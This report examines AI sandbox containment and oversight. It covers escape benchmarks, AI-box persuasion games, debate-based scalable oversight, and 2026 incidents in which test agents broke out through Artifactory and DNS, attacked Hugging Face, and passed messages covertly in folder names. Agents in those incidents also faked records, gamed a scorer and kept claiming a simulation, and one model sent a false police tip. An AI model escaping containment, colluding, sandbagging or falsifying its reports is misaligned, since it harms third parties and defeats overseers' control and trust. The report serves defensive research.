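A model may also score low on any of these tests because it isn't trying. AISI found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to evade automatic monitors. It found no models reasoning about doing this unprompted in more than 2,700 records of its own tests, but acknowledged that its monitors could have missed some. High scores don't have this problem, because a model can't fake an escape when success depends on reading a secret flag outside the container.

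### When nobody asks the agent to leave

Agents in SandboxEscapeBench try to escape because they are told to. A company that uses an agent to fix its billing program is more concerned that the agent might leave its sandbox because doing so would help it finish the job.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether agents try to get out of a sandbox. The agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of these cases.

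*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives more detail on Siren, which has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox, including Docker and gVisor containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. A hardened outer sandbox protects real systems. The task instructions may mention urgency or tell the agent to search for something, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what it finds. The agents run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

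Anthropic distinguishes reaching outside from what it calls misaligned use, in which the model uses an outside resource without any reasonable claim to permission. Claude Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of cases and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did it in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, although they still reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32%. Anthropic thinks training on respecting boundaries may explain some of the improvement but hasn't established the cause.

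These results suggest that a model's ability to escape and its tendency to misuse an escape can change separately. The best scores on SandboxEscapeBench and ExploitGym have risen quickly, although some newer models did worse than their predecessors. In Siren, misuse fell sharply across Anthropic's recent models. But a model may behave better when it suspects a test, and AISI has seen a few cases in which models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently.

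In Siren, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the instructions described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked a permission. For the newest models, attempts fell to about 2% of cases or fewer. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, and used a system called auto mode to check each action before it ran. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

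Writing clear instructions takes no special ability, so a firm whose staff are far less capable than its AI could do it right away. But instructions and reporting tools work only on a model that is inclined to follow rules, and containment is supposed to work whatever the model tries to do. Anthropic warns that these measures don't replace correct settings and repairs. Unlike the other two measures, auto mode can block an action even when the model ignores its instructions, provided that auto mode recognizes the action as harmful. Siren's sandboxes were all flawed on purpose, so its results don't show how often the same models would get out of a sound one.

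## People and weaker AI systems as overseers

Suppose the firm's billing agent asks an employee for permission to install a new software package and explains why. An allowlist would refuse an unlisted package whatever the explanation. The employee has to judge the explanation, and if the agent understands the software better than the employee does, it may be able to make a bad package look good. A capability gap can therefore help an AI directly against someone who has to interpret what it presents, even if the barrier has no flaw.

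According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), overseers may need to detect honest mistakes as well as unauthorized actions, and the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An overseer can fail by giving in to persuasion or by misjudging the evidence.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky's role-playing games were an early test of whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. One player acts as a captive AI and the other as its gatekeeper, and they exchange text messages for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had kept him in, but both let him out.

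The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may resist in any way, including by just refusing. The AI player may not offer real money or win by a trick, since the gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. The AI player also controls much of the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one, and the gatekeeper can't reply that the cure failed its tests. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, and can't consult friends or a committee.

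Other people later offered thousands of dollars to play. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games. Yudkowsky won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Three wins in five games would be weak evidence even if he had picked the gatekeepers at random, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But the gatekeepers volunteered, and after the first two games his policy was to accept only people who favored boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He made an exception for the high-stakes players, who seemed merely curious. Because the stakes and the kind of player changed together, nobody can tell which, if either, explains his losses.

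The secrecy is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky understandably didn't want people to read how he had won and say they would have acted differently, but without transcripts nobody can tell whether his arguments would work on a real guard. For example, a gatekeeper might have released the AI to make other people take the danger seriously, which a real guard would have no reason to do. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

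Other people's results are mixed. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. To check whether the win as the AI had been luck, Tuxedage played two more games against the highest bidders and lost both.

### AI persuasion in controlled studies

Francesco Salvi and colleagues have since measured how well AI persuades people by having 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debater in 64.4% of the pairs where the two differed in persuasiveness. An earlier version of the study with 820 people, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), found that without that information GPT-4's advantage was small enough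 to be due to chance.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply information.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with someone trying to raise that rating, and rated the policy again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved the rating, compared with a neutral chat:

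| Human persuaders | Change in rating (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

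The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. A cap on the length and pace of an AI's messages is a fixed rule that doesn't take great intelligence to enforce. The drawback is that a short message may leave out something the overseer needs to know.

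The AI's effect also faded with time, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. An overseer who had to wait before granting an unusual request might therefore be harder to persuade, although the study didn't cover waits of a day or a week. Yudkowsky's rules remove this defense, because when the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed.

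More worryingly, people could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

None of these studies asked anyone to break a rule, and the nearest evidence concerns small actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to 14,779 people about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but affected actions mainly among people who already did.

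Signing a petition is very different from letting an AI out. It takes almost no effort or sacrifice, and the participants hadn't been ordered to refuse and didn't risk losing a job. A guard would also know that the other party was an AI that might try persuasion, whereas the participants in the persuasion contest didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

But some differences favor the AI. It might talk to a guard every day for a year, and it needs to persuade the guard only once. If 1,000 overseers each had a one in 1,000 chance of giving in during a year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one gave in. If the petition results carry over, the guards most likely to give in are those who already think the rule is silly or the AI deserves its freedom. An employer could reduce that risk by choosing guards for their attitudes, and very intelligent guards might be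 no safer.

### Judging a more capable system's work

An AI that can get a harmful action approved as harmless doesn't have to persuade anyone to break a rule. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one method, debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer.

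The debate studies of 2024 gave mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), both studies found that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes Kenton's results as showing that oversight works in some conditions but breaks down when the gap is too large.

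Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success depends on the gap. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop or catch an opponent, and rated the players on the Elo scale from chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is H and the guard's is G, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard rated 400 points lower should therefore win one game in 11. Engels and colleagues measured general ability separately, using ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They then fitted lines to show how skill in each game rises with general ability, and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability:

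| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success | How skill rose with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | The judge's rose, the debaters' hardly did |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify one secret killer | 13.5% | Both rose, the villagers' faster |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Both rose, the attacker's faster |
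| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | The guard's rose, the AI's hardly did |

In Debate, 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The estimates generally fell as the capability gap grew, and levelled off near 50% in Debate. They are also calculated for the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one.

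This is the most direct support so far for Bengio's claim that a safeguard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. But the low figures depend heavily on the fitted lines. In the Backdoor Code games actually played, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest guards. Stronger attackers did better because more of their hidden faults worked, and those that worked were no harder to spot than weaker attackers' working faults. In Debate and Wargames, the opponent's general ability barely mattered, so a weak guard would have had similar trouble with a less capable opponent.

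The games leave out much of what matters in containment. The faults were simple enough that a person would often have noticed them, while real attacks can be spread over many files. The escape in Wargames happened only in a story, and another language model judged whether it succeeded. The models deceived because they were instructed to, and the two debaters never conspired against the judge. No opponent that fooled the guard then had to get past a real barrier. The models are also old now.

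More recent experiments suggest that a weak judge can do well with the right help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose answers to coding and logic problems, a second copy of it criticize them, and a weaker model decide whether they were correct. In one pairing, the strong model could solve 62.5% of the problems and the judge only 12.5%. The critic still raised the judge's score by 14 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

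The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. A firm could test for both problems before relying on such a judge. With only five pairings, the pattern may not hold generally. The method also depends on the critic being honest, and the critic is as capable as the system it criticizes.

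People benefit from debate too, but perhaps not enough. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 human judges on little-known scientific topics and arranged for about half to start with a wrong belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is a real improvement, but random guessing would score 50%. A single AI adviser did not help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

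The best method may depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than AISI had expected.

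### Rules that limit the overseer's discretion

Yudkowsky's gatekeeper can open the box, but a firm does not have to give that power to anyone who talks to the AI. It could let its night staff stop the billing agent but not widen the agent's network access. Only managers who never exchange messages with the agent could change that access. If the agent completely won over a member of the night staff, it would gain only that person's powers. It could still try to reach the managers through the staff, but it would have much less control over what the managers heard.

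This arrangement slows down exceptions, including justified ones. If the agent needs a harmless package at midnight to get invoices out by morning, the employee on duty may see that it is safe and still have to let the invoices go out late.

Another option is to require two people to approve anything unusual. The second approver adds less protection if both tend to make the same mistakes, and an argument that misleads one may well mislead the other, especially if they have similar training. Yudkowsky suggested a game in which a whole committee must agree to release the AI, but left it for others to test.

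In Carro and colleagues' work on groups, a weighted vote raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, a larger gain than debate gave single judges. But in discussions among similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups. It therefore seems wise to choose approvers with different backgrounds and have them record their decisions before they talk.

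Two approvers also refuse more good requests. If each wrongly refuses 10%, together they will block 19%. Reviewing 200 requests a day at five minutes per approver would also take about 33 hours of staff time daily.

A firm can avoid much of this judgment by accepting only work that a machine can check. It could release the billing agent's new code only if the code passes a fixed set of tests, whatever explanation the agent gives. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and every successful backdoor in Engels and colleagues' experiment had passed the program's original tests. A machine-checked proof covers more, but much of the most valuable work, such as business advice or experimental design, can't be checked mechanically at all. A firm that required mechanical checks would have to do without that work or have people do it.

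People can also make mistakes when carrying out a check that is itself sound, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts the person's error rate separately from the check's. Occasional mistakes matter little if the check has many rounds, as in the color-blind woman's test with the two balls, but a mistake repeated in every round would make the check worthless.

The last reply is to refuse whenever the overseer is in doubt. An AI then can't get a harmful action approved with an argument the overseer can't follow. It has to make the action look clearly safe, which is harder than making it look complicated. But an honest AI that is much more capable than its overseer will often have good ideas the overseer can't follow, and the firm will lose those ideas. The loss grows as the gap in capability widens.

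Frequent stops also slow work down. If an overseer has doubts about 2% of harmless actions, a 500-action job will stop ten times on average. Staff under pressure to finish may then approve actions without checking them properly, or dismiss real alarms, as happened in 2026.

An organization can still stop if it is willing to tolerate the delay. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk tests of that kind. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing only around the end of September, after several of its teams had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. A company whose customers could switch to a competitor during those weeks would find such a pause harder to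 accept.

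## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have since described several other cases of agents acting on real systems during tests. Nobody had planted flaws in the test environments' barriers or told the agents to leave, so these cases are better evidence of how containment fails in practice than a benchmark is.

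OpenAI and METR both published detailed accounts of the July incident on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers the barriers, the alarms and the repairs. METR studied how the agents behaved, using about 1,300 records of their runs, and agreed not to assess the barriers or OpenAI's response. Most public information about the barriers therefore comes from OpenAI, which brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

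### The way out of OpenAI's sandbox

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work to measure the most its models could do, so only the test environment was left to contain the agents.

Each agent's code ran in a container inside a virtual machine, and separate network controls were supposed to keep it off the internet. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could download packages from the internet for them. Every agent could therefore reach a complicated program that had its own internet connection.

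Agents were already misusing Artifactory during training that spring. On May 8 an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory. By May 26 other agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. On June 26 agents working on ExploitGym used a zero-day to gain administrator access to Artifactory, and within days they were running their own commands on it. They overloaded it, and it stopped working on July 4.

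OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, removed the login details all the agents shared, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Early the next day, agents got back on the internet through a different zero-day in Artifactory.

On July 9 two agents, working separately, took control of the virtual machines hosting their containers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what kind of fault let them do this. One agent then tried to connect to the internet directly. Network controls blocked the attempt, so it connected through Artifactory instead.

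The container failed and the rule against direct connections held, but neither had much effect on the agents' access to the internet. They had reached it through Artifactory the day before the first known takeover of a virtual machine, so a stronger container alone would not have kept them offline.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks or clues about the scoring. On July 10 one of them found 14 sets of working Hugging Face login details exposed online. The next day agents combined stolen access with zero-days in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of them and copied four private collections of source code. They went from one server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

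Agents first exploited a known flaw on July 19, when they noticed that the machine running one copy of Artifactory had a recently published flaw in its Linux kernel. They used it to break out of Artifactory's container, take over the machine and move on to connected systems inside OpenAI.

The same day, agents based on a different model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to become administrators again. Erasing an agent's memory after every run achieves little if agents can leave notes in a shared place that nobody clears.

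### Agents working together

METR found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart used Artifactory as a message board between July 8 and July 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on these tests, so most never used the message board.

In May and June, agents left each other notes in files. After the rebuild, they put their messages in folder names, which required no more permission than installing a package. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

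METR judged that the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time to work. For example, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the results. A builder who had tested the sandbox against one agent at a time would have underestimated the capability it had to contain. The separation between agents was itself a barrier, and it failed because they could all write to one shared service.

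The model that carried out most of the attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work in groups, among other things. Those traits may have mattered more than any difference in general ability, but their effects can't be separated in this incident.

The agents wanted to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't even help them cheat. OpenAI could have removed much of the agents'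 reason to leave by taking out the impossible tasks, although these aren't always easy to identify.

The agents also tried to fake the records of what they had done. METR found faked outputs in at least 96 of the records it examined. All of the fakes were small trials, but METR could not rule out having missed larger ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different periods. Recording everything inside a sandbox is less useful once an agent controls part of the system that makes the record. In this case, though, the preparations for faking an output were still visible in the agent's own record.

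### The missed alarms

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported scanning of OpenAI's internal network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop |
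| July 5 | Staff found that agents had become administrators of Artifactory | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face had detected an intruder | It cut off the intruder's access, and announced the attack on July 16 |
| July 17 | OpenAI had learned of the attack from the announcement | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
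| July 19 | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity around Artifactory | Staff investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence and realized they were probably investigating the same attack |

On June 27 the staff on call understood roughly what was happening and let it continue. They had connected the scanning to ExploitGym and had seen that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route through the network. A more intelligent overseer might have judged the danger better, but a rule to end the run after any unexplained use of a forbidden route would also have led to a better decision.

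The response on July 19 was slow as well as late. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. Almost four hours later, agents took over the machine that ran Artifactory, and staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. An automatic stop at the first alert could have prevented the worst of that day's damage inside OpenAI.

Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning, yet it cut them off six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Hugging Face may have been partly lucky, because METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended on July 12 for unknown reasons.

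OpenAI had a tool that might have caught the attack early. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and a second model can read this text and report anything suspicious. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was already monitoring many training runs and most internal coding this way, but not these tests. It also wrote that its current system would have paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

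This is plausible, because the agents were open in their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead. But the claim comes from OpenAI's own test after the event, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the June 27 alert had reached the right people two weeks before the breach.

Anthropic has had a milder version of the same problem. It found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

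### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the findings. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

In all four cases, Anthropic had told a model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that had built the environment, had misunderstood each other. This left the environment open to the internet, so the agents didn't have to break anything to get out.

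| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Recognized that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Kept insisting that everything was a simulation |
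| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The intrusions reported in July needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no password. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Neither had Anthropic or Irregular, although each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

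A much less capable defender could have prevented all this by trying to load a web page from inside the environment before the test began. Anthropic admitted that its main protection had been a single layer, the environment's setup. If that was wrong, only the model's own judgment could keep it off the internet.

Anthropic had skilled people. In April it had started a company-wide effort to improve its security, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort included setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic later wrote that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

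Anthropic searched its internal tests and found no model that had broken through the boundary of the company's own sandbox tooling, which is somewhat reassuring. But the four incidents don't show whether these models could have broken through a closed boundary, because none of the incidents involved one.

At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, but by September it had changed its mind. When its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning in a biased way and acting recklessly. The internal research model may also have stopped by luck, because it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points.

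Anthropic then checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior. The filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents, and auto mode would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

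This is the clearest case from 2026 in support of Bengio's view that a monitor must be as smart as what it monitors, because the model misled an overseer without showing any sign of trying to. Yet a simple alarm that reported any connection to an outside address would not have depended on what the model believed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions.

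### Agents that were allowed online

In August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, AISI said that it had found no resulting real-world harm and that the model had not escaped its sandbox.

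AISI's sandbox enforced its policy, but the policy let the agent reach real systems. A much stronger sandbox with the same policy, even one built on a kernel proved correct, would have allowed the same access. Limiting the agent to a short list of permitted addresses might have prevented most of it, but would have made the test less realistic.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of smaller cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government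 websites* (2026) reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide.

Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and thought they had done minimal harm. They still suggest that the trouble an agent can cause can depend more on its access than on its capability, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and filling in a form takes little capability.

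### What the companies changed

OpenAI's first fixes, on July 20, were drastic and simple. It blocked ExploitGym from running, required all code in this research environment to run in small virtual machines, and at first denied that code any outbound network access. It also cut the environment off from Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the environment.

OpenAI then began adding a second, independent set of network controls, so that one set limits the sandbox and the other limits the whole cluster of machines around it. It concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping controls that don't depend on each other. In the July incident, Artifactory was a common cause of failure, because the agents used it to get past both the network limits and the separation between runs.

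Anthropic's engineers point out that if login details never enter the sandbox, neither an outside attacker nor a model looking for a shortcut can steal them from it. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login details for Artifactory, and the agents used them to set up the first message board and then to become administrators.

OpenAI also now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June 27, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

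Anthropic built a live monitor that blocks an action if the model seems to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then ends the task and alerts a person. It also wrote rules for outside organizations that test its models without the usual safeguards. Under these rules, the sandbox should have no internet access by default. Testers should verify this before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, and tell the model plainly what it may not touch.

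Few of these measures require the defender to be more capable than the model, but they take time and money. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run of this type in late August.

### OpenAI's second escape

The new measures were soon tested. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reported that on September 20 an internal research model at OpenAI found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. The model was in training and was not supposed to have internet access. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reported that it used DNS to communicate with an outside chatbot.

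Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, a great improvement on the summer. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That was far longer than OpenAI's own 30-minute rule allowed.

Security engineers have known for decades that address lookups can carry hidden messages, so a defender without the model's abilities could have found this gap in advance by checking every service that the sandbox could still use and testing the shutdown before relying on it. But OpenAI had just spent two months strengthening its defenses with expert help and still left a gap that one of its models found. Small oversights matter more when an agent is capable, even if each is easy to fix.

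OpenAI paused work involving tools on its most capable models. In October it went further and announced that it would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Anthropic had also restricted internet access during testing that month. Both companies had tried to control how their models used the internet before they removed much of that access.

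### Zero-days and simpler failures

The table sorts the failures by kind. The last column gives a simple measure that would probably have prevented each one:

| Case | Kind of failure | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from May: agents left each other messages | Permitted access misused | A package store that agents could read but not write to |
| OpenAI, June 26: agents took over Artifactory | Zero-day | Removing the service |
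| OpenAI, July 8: agents reached the internet | Zero-day | Removing the service, or its internet connection |
| OpenAI, July 9: agents took over virtual machines | Not disclosed | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July 10: agents obtained users' login details | No barrier | Canceling login details that had leaked |
| Hugging Face, July 11: agents ran commands on its servers | Zero-days | No simple measure, though tighter permissions would have limited the damage |
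| OpenAI, July 19: agents took over the machine under Artifactory | Known flaw | A prompt update, or a virtual machine around the service |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Misconfiguration | Checking the connection before each test |
| AISI, August | Permitted access misused | A short list of permitted addresses |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Misconfiguration | Blocking lookups of outside addresses |
| Anthropic, October 9 report | Mostly permitted access misused | No live internet access during tests |

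The zero-days are the best evidence here that the builder must match the AI's capability. In under three weeks, agents found at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, all of which JFrog and OpenAI had missed. After OpenAI blocked one, the agents were back on the internet within a day of the tests resuming. If OpenAI had kept Artifactory and tried to find its flaws before the agents did, it might well have needed tools as capable as the agents.

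OpenAI didn't have to win that race, because it could remove the service. It could have done so in June without knowing about any of the zero-days, because it already knew that Artifactory had an internet connection and that every agent could reach it. Some agents need packages, but a builder can copy a fixed set into the sandbox beforehand. This is less convenient, because somebody has to decide in advance what the agent will need, but the copy can't fetch anything from the internet or carry messages between agents.

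Hugging Face had less choice because its business is to accept and process strangers' files, and it can't do that without software that opens them. The claim that a defender must match the AI's capability is more convincing here, although Hugging Face is an ordinary company with a public network and wasn't trying to contain anything.

McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the OpenAI incident was mainly about containment and that security practices three decades old still determine the outcome. McKerchar writes for Sophos, a security company that sells such defenses, but the table mostly supports the argument. OpenAI emphasizes its agents' capabilities more, and warns that groups of agents can find gaps and combine them at machine speed. Both are probably right. Old practices would have stopped most of these agents, but the agents exploited every lapse much faster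 than human attackers usually do.

Several simple barriers did hold, and none of them depended on working out what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection on July 9. Modal, a cloud company, reported that its isolation was intact even though an agent had taken over a customer's application on its platform. One GPT-5.6 agent stole login details from a Hugging Face server, but those details didn't have the permissions needed to read other secrets. The public registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour.

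### How typical these cases are

Most of these models were running without their usual safeguards, and many had instructions to attack something. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. These incidents therefore exaggerate how often an ordinary customer's agent would try to leave its sandbox. But they are a fairer test of barriers than ordinary use is, because containment is supposed to work even when a model's own restraint fails.

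The number of known cases also depends on who searched and how. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 runs, missed the January incident because it left out some records. The company then scanned about 481 million records. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as serious as the four already known. That is good evidence that Anthropic's records hold few other obvious cases, although a Claude model reviewing other Claude models might share their blind spots. Developers that have published no such search may have had just as many incidents.

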